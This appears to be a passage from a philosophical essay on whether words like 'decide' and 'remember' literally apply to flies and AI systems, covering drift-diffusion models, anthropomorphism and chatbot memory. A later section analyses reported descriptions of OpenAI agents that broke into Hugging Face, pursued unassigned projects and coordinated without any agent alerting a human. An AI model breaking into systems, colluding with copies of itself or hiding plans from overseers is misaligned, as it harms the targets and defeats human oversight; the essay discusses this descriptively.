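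Literalism is a claim about what the scientists mean, so it could be right even if they are wrong about flies. As Figdor says in *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, the research might all be bad science, and people might be the only things with mental capacities. "Flies decide" would then be false, but "decide" would still have its ordinary sense.

Figdor rejects the idea that the human case sets the standard. We learn what seeing is from our own case, yet a mantis shrimp really sees, even though its eyes are different from ours. Human vision is just one kind of vision, and Figdor thinks scientists are starting to treat deciding and preferring the same way. In *Cognition beyond the human domain*, García Rodríguez (2020) explains Figdor's comparison with gold. People first recognized gold by its appearance, but chemists found a better criterion, its atomic number, which excludes pyrite even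 though pyrite looks like gold.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Figdor relies most on a mathematical model of simple choices, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed from experiments on people. For example, a student might have to press one of two keys to say whether a picture matches an earlier one. According to this drift-diffusion model, the student gathers noisy evidence until there is enough of it for one answer. A number, X, represents the balance of the evidence. It starts at 0 and changes in each short interval of time, Δt:

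new X = old X + v × Δt + noise

The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence favours the correct answer, so it is larger for easier choices. The student answers correctly if X reaches a threshold, a, and wrongly if X reaches −a first. If the noise has a strength of 1, it follows that:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formulas give these results for an easy and a hard choice, each with a low and a high threshold:

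| Choice | v | a | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hasty | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Easy, careful | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Hard, hasty | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hard, careful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

A higher threshold makes the answers slower but more accurate because, as *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* explains, the accumulated evidence becomes more reliable with time. A careful student can be as accurate on the hard choice as a hasty student is on the easy one, but takes four times as long.

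In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies that had to choose between two concentrations of an odour. The model predicts that flies will be slower and less accurate when the concentrations are closer together. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, reports that the experimenters found both effects. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than other flies to reach similar accuracy. Figdor, in *The Evidence*, adds that researchers have linked the same family of genes to cognitive deficits in people.

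Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, later manipulated neurons whose voltage builds up as a fly smells an odour. While a fly was choosing, they used light to add a single brief pulse of voltage to these neurons. The flies chose sooner and were only slightly less accurate, as they would be if the pulse had counted as one more piece of evidence.

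### Figdor's case for one meaning

Scientists often try a model on new subjects, and they can't force the data to fit. Figdor's example is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Researchers first used it for sharks and the fish they eat, and later for foxes and rabbits, and for wages and jobs. When a model of decision-making fits flies, Figdor takes this as strong but not conclusive evidence that flies make decisions. She considers such evidence more objective than our impression of how much a fly resembles us.

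Figdor compares the inference with a familiar argument for other minds. My mental states cause my behaviour, and other people behave much as I do, so the simplest explanation is that they have mental states too. Similarly, the same equations describe my choices and the fly's, so the simplest explanation is that the equations refer to the same process in both of us. She argues that anyone who accepts the first argument needs a good reason to reject the second, and that "it's only a fly" is not one.

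Figdor also argues against three other readings of what the scientists write. The first is that their sentences are nonsense because they break the rules for using mental words. She answers that the rules have changed, and that a successful model now helps justify a scientist's use of these words.

On the second reading, the sentences are metaphors. Scientists often signal the metaphors they use. *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body* mentions that people have compared neurons to the members of a jury, but uses "decision making" without any such signal. This supports Figdor only modestly, because worn-out metaphors carry no signal either. Her main objection is that calling "decide" a metaphor assumes its literal meaning is limited to people and similar animals, which is the point in dispute. According to García Rodríguez, she finds that the usual tests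 for metaphor either give no clear result or rest on the same assumption.

The third reading is that "decide" has a technical sense when scientists apply it to flies. It might refer only to a pattern of behaviour, or to a weaker version of what people have, which Figdor calls "exsanguinated", or drained of blood. In *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor replies that nobody has given a principled reason for the word to have one sense for people and another for flies. If a model's good fit shows only a pattern of behaviour in flies, it shows no more than that in students. Her opponents also can't appeal to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs to anything whose behaviour they help us predict, because it treats people and flies alike.

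Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues instead that most of these uses merely extend senses the words already had, some of which may concern only behaviour. In one such sense, mentioned earlier, a motor "wants" a tune-up. A biologist who writes that a plant wants light may mean little more than this, in which case the sentence is literally true but doesn't credit the plant with anything like a person's desire. This explanation is harder for Figdor to dismiss, because English had these senses long before anybody modelled a fly. Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, nevertheless concludes that Machery's and Drayson's criticisms leave her view stronger. Machery's explanation seems to work better for "want" than for "decide", which has no equally obvious sense for things without minds.

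### Why a shared model may not be enough

Drayson points out that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, because density and speed are related in the same way in both, but nobody concludes from this that traffic is a liquid. Figdor's own example has the same weakness, because when the equations for predators and prey fit wages and jobs, economists don't conclude that wages and jobs are literally predator and prey.

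Drayson also doubts that the drift-diffusion model is evidence of decision-making even in people. Psychologists already assumed that people make decisions when they built it, so its success can help explain how people decide but isn't evidence that they do. Some other models describe how a person states a problem, recalls the options, picks a rule and compares the options by it. Nobody has successfully applied these to flies, which counts against the claim that flies make decisions. Figdor accepts that evidence of this kind can outweigh a good fit. She says that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, that would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but we would have good scientific reasons to deny it. Drayson thinks we may have such reasons about flies too.

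Suppose we hang a bucket from each end of a beam, under two taps that drip irregularly. A catch holds the beam level until one bucket is heavier than the other by a set amount. The beam will usually tip towards the faster tap. With a stiffer catch, it takes longer to tip but is more likely to tip the right way, much as in the table. The apparatus literally accumulates water until the difference in weight reaches a threshold, but few people would say that it decides which tap is faster.

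Wong and colleagues' experiment answers part of Drayson's objection. Something inside the fly really does build up and trigger a choice, whereas traffic is made of cars, not liquid. But the buckets fill up too, so if the fly decides and the buckets do not, the difference must lie in something the model's equations leave out. For instance, a fly can learn to approach or avoid an odour, and can do many other things with what it smells. These abilities are good reasons for saying that it decides.

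In *Reply to Figdor* (2020), García Rodríguez makes a related objection, that a philosopher can't use scientists' practice to prove what the scientists assumed. Figdor writes in her book that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The experimenters took that for granted and asked what difference the mutation made. Figdor defends the strength of her argument in her own reply, *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (2020), and García Rodríguez reports her as saying that scientists who extend a model are entitled to make such an assumption. He agrees that they are, but his objection still seems right. The fit supports the claim that flies decide in something like the way people do, provided that they decide at all.

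### What "decide" would refer to

Figdor says she hasn't argued for a specific definition of "decide". This is a gap in the comparison with gold, because chemists know that all gold is made of atoms with 79 protons. If "decide" refers to whatever fits the drift-diffusion model, the buckets decide. If it refers to something else, we need to know what that is before we can look for it in a fly or a machine.

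Smortchkova's review of the book, also titled *Pieces of Mind*, suggests that "decide" may have changed its meaning before it was applied to flies. The psychologists' model was already a highly abstract version of what people do when they decide. Spending a month deciding whether to emigrate is very different from pressing a key to say that two pictures match. "Decide" may therefore mean the same for the fly and for the student at the keyboard, but be a technical term in both cases.

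García Rodríguez doubts that all deciders must share one feature. Apples are more typical fruits than blackcurrants, which are sharp, or cucumbers, which people don't eat for dessert, but all three are fully fruits. In the same way, people might be typical deciders and flies untypical ones. Figdor accepts this way of classifying things and says it is compatible with Literalism. It can count flies as deciders, but it may be too broad. García Rodríguez counts a process as cognitive if it has at least one feature from his list, and one of those features is fitting a mathematical model, so the buckets would seem to qualify.

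Drayson also separates the question whether flies decide from whether the word "decide" has changed its meaning. Figdor believes that our concepts were centred on people and are now changing radically. But finding more examples of something doesn't by itself change the meaning of its name. When Europeans first saw black swans in Australia, they learned something about swans, and the word "swan" could keep its meaning. Drayson adds that the main theories of the mind never limited mental states to people. Functionalism notoriously allows that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could have them. If Drayson is right, a Literalist could drop the talk of conceptual change and say, as Masley does of "lift", that the meaning was wide enough all along.

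### Trying the argument on language models

Figdor applies Literalism only to living things. She calls this limit "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and thinks that advances in AI may remove it. In an interview for Swarthmore College Bulletin's *Mind Matters*, however, she said she was still thinking about AI. The form of her argument does not require a subject to be alive, so we can ask whether models of human and animal decisions also fit language models.

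*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction that neuroscientists have used with animals. The prediction assumes that a choice depends on a noisy balance of evidence, and that confidence depends on how far the balance is from zero. When the evidence is strong, a correct choice will usually be confident. A wrong choice occurs only if noise pushes the balance to the other side of zero, and the balance will usually end up just past zero, where confidence is low. So as the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct choices and fall on wrong ones.

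The researchers used the difference between a model's scores for the two possible answers as the balance. A language model gives the same scores whenever it receives the same picture, so they produced the variation by changing irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of shapes. They found the predicted pattern in four models that can process images, on three simple visual tasks and one memory task. In complex visual reasoning, the scores still helped predict which answers were correct, but the full pattern did not appear.

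This is the kind of evidence Figdor asks for, and it suggests that in simple tasks the models' choices depend on something like a balance of evidence. It doesn't show that they build up this balance over time, as the student and the fly do. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested that more directly. They showed seven relatively small language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A running total is enough to solve the task:

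new total = old total + x

Here x is 1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for any other letter. This is the drift-diffusion equation without the noise or the threshold that ends a trial early. Each letter should have the same influence on the answer wherever it comes in the series.

When the models had to answer at once, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and the models did about as well as guessing. Playing ten games in a row with feedback made them less accurate but more confident. When they could write out their reasoning first, all the letters had nearly equal influence. But in the examples the researchers inspected, the models did this by recounting the letters, which suggests they had not kept a running total.

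On this evidence, the drift-diffusion model does not describe how these language models answer. That doesn't rule out that they make decisions, because the drift-diffusion model describes only quick choices. A person with the letters written down on paper would probably recount them too.

Drayson's objections may be weaker against machines than against flies. Drayson notes that models that describe decisions as steps in information processing are not tied to biology. A language model that lists the options, writes down a rule and compares the options by it at least writes out the right steps, which no fly does. A critic would ask whether those steps produce the answer, since a model might write them out and reach its answer in some other way.

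*Against the mind package view of minds* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) criticizes the assumption that a thing has either all mental properties or none. The objection that a machine cannot decide anything because it feels nothing relies on this assumption. If a thing can have some mental properties without others, a machine without feelings might still decide, and we would need to look for each property separately.

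### What behaves like a human being

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would have objected to the whole approach. In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he writes that only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, can we say that it sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. He is making a point about what these words mean, not reporting a discovery about which things are conscious. He thinks we learn the words together with people's behaviour, and that without anything like this behaviour we wouldn't know what we were claiming.

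A few sections later, Wittgenstein asks the reader to imagine that a stone has sensations, and finds nothing about the stone that the idea could apply to. When he turns to a wriggling fly, he finds it possible to talk of pain. So his condition doesn't exclude flies, and it can be met to different degrees. Plants and bacteria meet it much less well, because they have hardly any behaviour that we could recognize as expressing anything.

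His follower Peter Hacker uses the condition to question Figdor's idea of evidence. In a passage quoted in the discussion under Figdor's post, Hacker imagines someone groaning on the ground with a broken leg. He says it would be misleading to call the groans good evidence of pain, because that suggests there could be better evidence. We learn what "pain" means partly from people groaning in such circumstances. Similarly, on this view, we explain what a decision is by giving examples of people deciding, not by fitting equations to them. Figdor replies that human choices are examples of decisions, but that this doesn't make them the only ones.

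In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett criticize colleagues who write that the brain decides or that neurons believe things. They call this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it attributes to a part of a person what belongs only to the whole. A woman needs her brain to decide, just as she needs her legs to run, but the woman herself does the deciding and the running.

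Figdor answers with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Planets rotate, and so do the atomic nuclei inside them, so there is no general rule against ascribing an activity to both a whole and its parts. But the running woman shows that some verbs apply only to the whole, and Bennett and Hacker claim that mental verbs are like "run". To answer them, Figdor has to show that "decide" is more like "rotate". A model that fits neurons would help only if fitting the model were enough for deciding, and the buckets suggest that it isn't. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor also rejects the common view that we can explain a mind only by dividing it into parts with ever "stupider" capacities.

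Even if Bennett and Hacker are right about parts, their argument only partly applies to machines. It counts against saying that one layer of a language model understands a question, or that the weights remember a date. It doesn't apply to a fly, which is a whole animal, and by itself it doesn't rule out using these words for a whole robot or chatbot. With a chatbot, however, we have to specify what the whole includes. If the program around the model, rather than the model itself, stores a user's name, "the chatbot remembers" may be acceptable even though "the language model remembers" is not.

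Wittgenstein's condition reaches further, because it applies to whole things. In section 360, he considers the statement that a machine surely cannot think. He says that it isn't an empirical statement, and that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. He adds that we also say it of dolls and ghosts. A pocket calculator is hardly like a human being. A chatbot is very like one in conversation, since it answers questions, corrects itself and asks what the user meant, but it doesn't wince or go hungry. The behaviour it lacks is most of what gave "sees" and "is in pain" their meaning. But much of the behaviour relevant to "understands the question" is what someone says next, and a chatbot can supply that. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about conversation without understanding, challenges the idea that this could ever be enough for understanding.

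Applied to machines, Wittgenstein's condition is most restrictive about words for feeling and perception and least restrictive about words for abilities that people show through language. It concerns only whether using a word makes sense, not whether the resulting sentence is true, so "the chatbot understood the question" can make sense and still be false.

### Whether submarines can swim

Usage also changes, and a rule about what we can say today may not last. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The AP did contradict such talk in 2026, but it is certainly far more common than it was in 1950.

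Usage can change because people discover that something new has the property a word always named, as Figdor believes has happened with deciding. It can also change because people start using the word for a different property. If everyone began to call dolphins "fish" again, the sentence "Dolphins are fish" would become true, but the animals would be the same as before. Likewise, if "understands" came to mean "gives good answers", it would be true to say that many machines understand, but that would not show that people who denied it before the change were mistaken.

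Dijkstra, who disliked human terms for computers, said in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. In English, aircraft "fly" as birds do, but submarines don't "swim", although they move through water as fish do. We learn very little about aircraft or submarines from this difference. The Russian verb *plavat'* covers both swimmers and ships, and a Russian who uses it of a submarine doesn't disagree with an English sailor who says that the submarine "sails".

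If two engineers agree on everything a thermostat can do, but only one is willing to say that it "knows" the temperature, they disagree at most about English. Similarly, two biologists who agree on everything about a fly's neurons and behaviour may still differ over whether to call its choice a decision, and another experiment may not settle the question.

The comparison works for submarines because nobody doubts how they move or what they can do, so once a crew has settled on "sail" there is nothing more to find out. People do have such doubts about language models. A lawyer who asks whether a model understands a contract may want to know whether it will detect a conflict between two clauses that nobody has pointed out, and choosing a verb will not tell her. Whether a machine feels anything is also a question about the machine rather than about English, so someone who decides to say that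 it "suffers", or to avoid the word, may still be wrong about it.

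## Checking for human content that does not belong

A mental word can be true of a machine and still lead people to believe false things about it. If "decide" applies literally to flies, a reader who learns that a fly decided may still wrongly picture it fretting over the choice. Critics sometimes call adding human content in this way the pathetic fallacy, though the phrase has changed its meaning since Ruskin introduced it.

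### Ruskin's foam

Ruskin's *Of the ‘pathetic fallacy’*, a chapter of *Modern Painters* (1856), is about poetry. By "pathetic" he means emotional, and by "fallacy" a false appearance, not a mistake in reasoning. He distinguishes two ways poets describe things falsely. In "wilful fancy", a poet calls a crocus a spendthrift with a cup of gold, knowing that it is a hardy, saffron-coloured plant and not expecting anyone to believe otherwise. In the pathetic fallacy, strong feeling leads the speaker into error.

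Ruskin's example comes from Charles Kingsley's novel *Alton Locke*, in which men row a drowned girl ashore across "the cruel, crawling foam". Foam is not cruel and does not crawl, and Ruskin thinks that only a mind unbalanced by grief would see it that way, but he likes the lines because they are true to sorrow. The Victorian Web's *Ruskin's Discussion of the Pathetic Fallacy* compares the effect to a tone of voice. Readers know what foam is like, so they can tell from the distortion what the speaker feels.

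Ruskin ranks poets by how well they see things when they feel strongly. A man who doesn't care about primroses sees a primrose accurately, but he isn't a poet. Poets of the second order, such as Keats and Tennyson, see falsely because they feel strongly. Poets of the first order, such as Homer and Dante, feel just as strongly and still see accurately. Ruskin puts prophets in a class of their own, because what they see would overwhelm anyone. Dante compares souls falling from a river bank to dead leaves without confusing the two. When Coleridge writes that the last red leaf on a tree "dances as often as dance it can", Ruskin objects that Coleridge imagines life and will in a leaf that has neither.

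Ruskin also admires a character in Wordsworth, a betrayed woman who hears a bird sing "as if he wished" heaven to listen. Her "as if" shows that she knows the bird has no such wish. Birds do sing to be heard, but by other birds. Ruskin is much harsher on writers who use such expressions "in cool blood", with no grief to excuse them, and habitually call the sea "remorseless floods".

### From poets to scientists

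Later writers kept the phrase "pathetic fallacy" but no longer tied it to strong feeling. In *The Life of Reason* (1905), the philosopher George Santayana applies it to the general habit of attributing minds to things. He considers the habit normal and usually mistaken, but allows an exception for animals that are like the observer and in a similar state, as when panic spreads through a herd. Ogden (2009) uses the phrase to accuse Hartshorne of treating experience, a "local" variable, as a "cosmic" one that applies to everything. Some guides to scientific writing also warn against the pathetic fallacy, and a stock example is "Nature abhors a vacuum".

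This change made the charge more serious. Kingsley's readers know that foam isn't cruel, so the line doesn't mislead them. People read a paper about flies or language models to learn what these things are like, and most of them can't correct a false description themselves.

The charge also became harder to prove. Ruskin could assume that foam isn't cruel, but whether flies decide is in dispute. A critic who accuses a biologist of the pathetic fallacy therefore needs evidence that flies don't decide.

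### Why people see minds so easily

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. They probably didn't believe that a triangle can be afraid, just as cinema audiences don't believe that a drawing of a mouse can be. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people use mental words than of what they believe. The movements also reflected real intentions, those of the people who made the film.

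One explanation for this readiness is that missing an agent can cost far more than imagining one. The psychologist Justin Barrett, following the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, argues that evolution favoured people who were too quick to detect agents. Suppose that running from a harmless bush costs 1 unit of effort, while ignoring a real predator costs 99. If *p* is the probability that the rustling comes from a predator, running is the better choice when:

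99 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever *p* is more than 1%, so someone who follows the rule could be wrong almost 99 times in 100 and still be right to run. If our sense that something has a mind works like this, it helps us avoid danger but is weak evidence that a mind is there.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain in 2007 why people attribute human traits more on some occasions than on others. Their theory has three factors:

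- **Knowledge of people.** We know more about human minds than about any other kind, so we tend to use that knowledge when a thing looks or acts like a person.
- **The wish to understand and predict.** People are more likely to say that a computer has a mind of its own when it keeps going wrong.
- **The wish for company.** In a later study by Epley and colleagues, lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

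A chatbot can trigger all three factors because it talks like a person, its answers are hard to predict and it is always available. Troy (2026), in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, points out that until recently, anything that spoke fluently about its thoughts and feelings was almost certainly human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It adds that the impression may persist even in people who know they are talking to a program.

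None of this shows that any particular attribution is false. People use the same abilities to recognize that a friend is upset, and they are often right. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) complains that critics diagnose people who think AI might be conscious instead of answering their arguments. The complaint is fair, because the psychology is only a reason to look for evidence beyond the impression itself.

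### The opposite error

The best-known rule against attributing too much comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony put his head through one gap in the railings after another until he happened to lift the latch, and he needed about three weeks to become good at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

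Critics have asked what makes one faculty lower than another, and why we should presume that animals use the lower one. In 2008 the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed giving up the rule and accepting an explanation, whether it involves a higher or a lower faculty, only if the evidence favours it over its rivals. Morgan had already gone some way towards this by adding, after he first stated his rule, that it doesn't exclude a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Morgan's record of how Tony learned counted against the visitor's explanation, and a preference for lower faculties added little to that evidence.

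In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal introduced the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to see human-like traits in animals, or animal-like traits in ourselves. He argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are also similar. This argument depends on common descent, so it doesn't apply to machines as it stands.

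Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face, offered a partial substitute for common descent in an interview with Patel. Developers first train AI agents to imitate human text, which gives them human concepts, and then reward them for succeeding at difficult tasks, which leads them to pursue goals. This is a good reason to expect human-like behaviour, but a weaker reason than common descent to expect similar processes behind it, because a system can learn to write what people write and still produce it in a very different way.

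The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes another source of error, which he calls anthropofabulation. We often compare animals with an idealized picture of ourselves. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and hardly anyone believed that its position had mattered. A critic who says that a language model did not really decide, because the reason it gave was not what produced its answer, would have to say the same of the shoppers.

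Describing people more modestly has risks too. Dijkstra thought a more serious consequence of using human terms for machines was that people also start to describe human beings mechanically (quoted in Bender and Katz, 2026). He thought some writers on computer-assisted learning had reduced education to something like conditioning reflexes. The stockings show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not that they never have any.

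Hartshorne called the opposite of the pathetic fallacy the "prosaic fallacy", the error of supposing that the world is as dull as our unimaginative habits of thought make it seem. As a panpsychist, he believed that people commit it whenever they call an atom lifeless. Anyone who doesn't share his view of atoms will want evidence that they are wrong to do so, just as a biologist can fairly demand evidence that flies don't decide.

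### Listing and marking the implications

It is easier to avoid both errors if we stop asking whether a word fits as a whole and consider its implications separately.

1. List what the word implies when we use it of a person.
2. Mark each implication as supported, unsupported or contradicted by what we know about the system.
3. Restate the claim with only the supported implications.

The list should contain only what is true of actual people, or we will repeat the mistake Buckner describes. The inference test is a good way to make it.

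An implication is unsupported if the evidence doesn't show that it holds, and contradicted if the evidence shows that it is false. The restatement can leave out "the agent was afraid" if that is unsupported, but saying that the agent felt nothing would need separate evidence. If nearly every implication is supported, the original word can stay.

### The words for the Hugging Face incident

Patel's account of the break-in, published on August 29, 2026, is a good example to apply this procedure to. Patel called groups of OpenAI's agents "civilizations", wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement", and described some as sacrificing themselves. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) lays out the dispute that the account started. Olson notes that neither of the detailed reports on the incident mentions civilizations.

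Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". A day before Patel's account appeared, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind had urged AI safety researchers to drop loaded words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide", in reply to Yudkowsky, who had used such words for the same agents. Shevlin, also at Google DeepMind, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. Hurley concludes that nothing, including a person's employer, reliably predicts which side they take.

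Hurley lists three reasons for avoiding such words: they may go beyond the evidence, take responsibility away from companies, or encourage the public to give AI systems a moral standing they haven't earned. Only the first is a reason to think a description is false. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who combined the first two reasons when he denied that the agents wanted to sacrifice themselves and blamed the race between AI companies. But Goedecke points out that if OpenAI's interns had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be responsible, and nobody would need to deny that interns have minds.

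In an addendum, Patel defended the language of "intention, motivation, and collaboration" on the ground that the agents' behaviour makes no sense without it. That may be true of some of Patel's words and false of others. "Self-sacrifice" can be marked as follows, mostly from what Cotra told Patel about the transcripts:

| What "she sacrificed herself" implies | What we know about the agents | Mark |
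|---|---|---|
| Her act put something of hers at risk. | Agents that served as test subjects risked failing their own tasks. | Supported |
| Others benefited. | Other agents could build on the results. | Supported |
| She did it for their sake. | Agents accepted the risk for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one. | Supported |
| She could have declined. | Some agents considered it and declined. | Supported |
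| Her life ended. | The same model went on running as other agents. | Contradicted |
| She gave up a life she valued, perhaps in fear. | The transcripts can't show whether anything mattered to the agents in this way. | Unsupported |
| She deserves our gratitude. | This depends largely on the two rows above. | Unsupported |

The third row is the most doubtful. The agents themselves wrote of "sacrifice", but this is weak evidence because the word is common in the text that models train on. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, by Shalizi and a co-author, argues that such systems both tell and act out stories from that text. The agents' pattern of choices is better evidence, because an agent only repeating a noble word would be less likely to distinguish large benefits from small ones.

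Patel suggested another explanation, that earlier training may have rewarded agents jointly, so that each did better when the others succeeded. If so, the agents gave up less than it seems. But this would mainly explain where the tendency came from. Evolution may similarly explain why people make sacrifices for their brothers, but that doesn't stop them from being sacrifices.

If we keep only the supported implications, the claim becomes "Some agents risked failing their own tasks when this would greatly help other agents, and some considered doing so and declined." Here "considered" refers to reasoning that the agents wrote out. This version is duller than Patel's, but it keeps what alarmed Yudkowsky, that agents would accept a loss to benefit the group. It also leaves out the implication of death, which Kasirzadeh objected to. Almost nothing of "suicide" remains, because the word mainly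 adds that someone's life has ended.

Most of what "giddy with excitement" implies is also unsupported. Gizmodo reports that agents sent some messages in capital letters, which looked like excitement at a discovery. That supports "The agents sent emphatic messages", but not the claim that they felt anything.

"Civilization" describes a group, but it also implies much about the members. The Blaze's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher known as roon called the word apt because the agents developed technology together and engaged in forms of trade. Patel added that they had organized themselves into hierarchies. These implications are supported, but a civilization usually lasts for generations, and Patel's three civilizations followed one another within three months.

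The word also suggests conquest. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) remarks that if the agents are Romans, humans are the barbarians. This picture doesn't fit Cotra's description well, because the agents barely thought about humans in the transcripts that the investigators studied. The sentence "The agents formed organized groups that divided work and shared methods" keeps what the evidence supports. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses "sociomorphing" to mean perceiving social abilities that are real but not human. That term may describe the sound part of Patel's account better than "anthropomorphism" does.

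The members of a civilization are also separate people who have grown up apart and often disagree. Patel had once expected any conspiracy among AI agents to collapse as soon as one of them gave the others away, which would be reasonable to expect of a thousand people. But none of these agents alerted a human. Patel now thinks one reason is that they were copies of the same model with similar prompts, so that "it's like one guy, really". Patel told Cotra that in some respects we should avoid anthropomorphizing such systems, because training could make them far more cooperative than people. In this case, the human content that didn't belong was the assumption that the agents would act like separate people, and it made them seem less dangerous than they were.

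Shevlin's warning is easier to assess if we check the word "tool" in the same way. Calling something just a tool implies that it does nothing until someone uses it, makes no plans and feels nothing. The agents started projects that nobody had assigned to them and wrote plans and backup plans, so the evidence contradicts the first two implications. Whether they feel anything remains open, though many people on both sides of the dispute accept that they don't. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, compared the agents to a CPU thread, a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out. He may have meant only that the agents have no desires, which needs an argument. He may instead have meant that they are no harder to predict than an ordinary program, but the incident is strong evidence against that.

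Roon argued that picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people for the future better than avoiding such pictures altogether. This resembles the reason for running from a rustling bush, since it can be sensible to guard against agents planning together against their developers' wishes even if that is unlikely. But a low probability would not justify reporting that they had done so, and even good evidence of joint planning would not show that the agents were giddy.

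## Worked case: memory

"Remember" is probably the easiest mental word to check against evidence about a machine, because stored information has to be somewhere, and an engineer can look for it or delete it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that she is allergic to nuts. In June she asks it for a cake recipe, and it suggests one without nuts. She says it remembers her allergy. She might also say it remembers the capital of Hungary, the opening of a novel, or what she typed two minutes ago.

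These sentences concern different things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* separates three places where a chatbot can keep information: the weights, the context window, and storage that the product keeps outside the model. Text that a model reproduces word for word also comes from the weights, but it needs different evidence, so it has its own row here:

| | Contents | Place | Duration | Retrieval |
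|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A lossy compression of the training text | Weights | Until someone retrains or edits the model | The question makes the right answer probable. |
| Conversation | The exact text so far | Context window | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the window | Attention draws on the text for each new token. |
| Saved notes | Facts about the user, or records of past conversations | A database outside the model | Until someone deletes them | The program copies notes into the context window. |
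| Recited text | A passage of training text | Weights | Until someone retrains or edits the model | The start of the passage makes each next word probable. |

Users often confuse a chatbot's weights, its conversation logs and its saved notes. Someone who tells a chatbot a secret may fear that the secret is now in its weights. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but the company may keep a log of the conversation and train a later model on it. Someone else may delete a conversation without realizing that the program had already saved a note from it.

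### Where the system ends

The formal definition of memory requires only that earlier inputs can affect the output. Whether a chatbot meets this definition depends on what we count as the system.

For a language model alone, with its weights fixed, the same text in the context window gives the same probabilities for the next token, whatever the model processed earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes language models as functions that are "memory-less between calls". The program chooses tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same text can differ, but the difference doesn't depend on earlier calls.

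If the system is one conversation, the input is only the user's latest message, and the state is everything written before it:

next state = state + message + answer

Suppose two conversations end with "Suggest a cake." If one began with "I'm allergic to nuts" and the other with "I love almonds", the answers will probably differ, so the conversation has memory. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out that this information disappears when the session ends or the context window runs out.

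The product with its saved notes also has memory across conversations, which the woman relies on in June. A program could add every old conversation to the context window, but the text would eventually outgrow it. The computation needed for attention also rises with the square of the text's length, so twice as much text takes about four times as much computation. The Auton framework instead moves information from a detailed, short-lived record to a compressed, lasting one. This idea comes from the way brains consolidate memories.

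We can also extend the boundary back in time to include the system's training. The weights are then part of its state, because different training text would have produced different weights and different answers. People who disagree about whether a language model has no memory or an enormous one may therefore both be right, because they may be drawing the boundary at different points.

### How much the weights can hold

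*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information a model can memorize. Correct answers are a poor measure of memorization, because a model may produce them by applying a general rule. For example, a model might give all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ even if that calculation was not in its training data.

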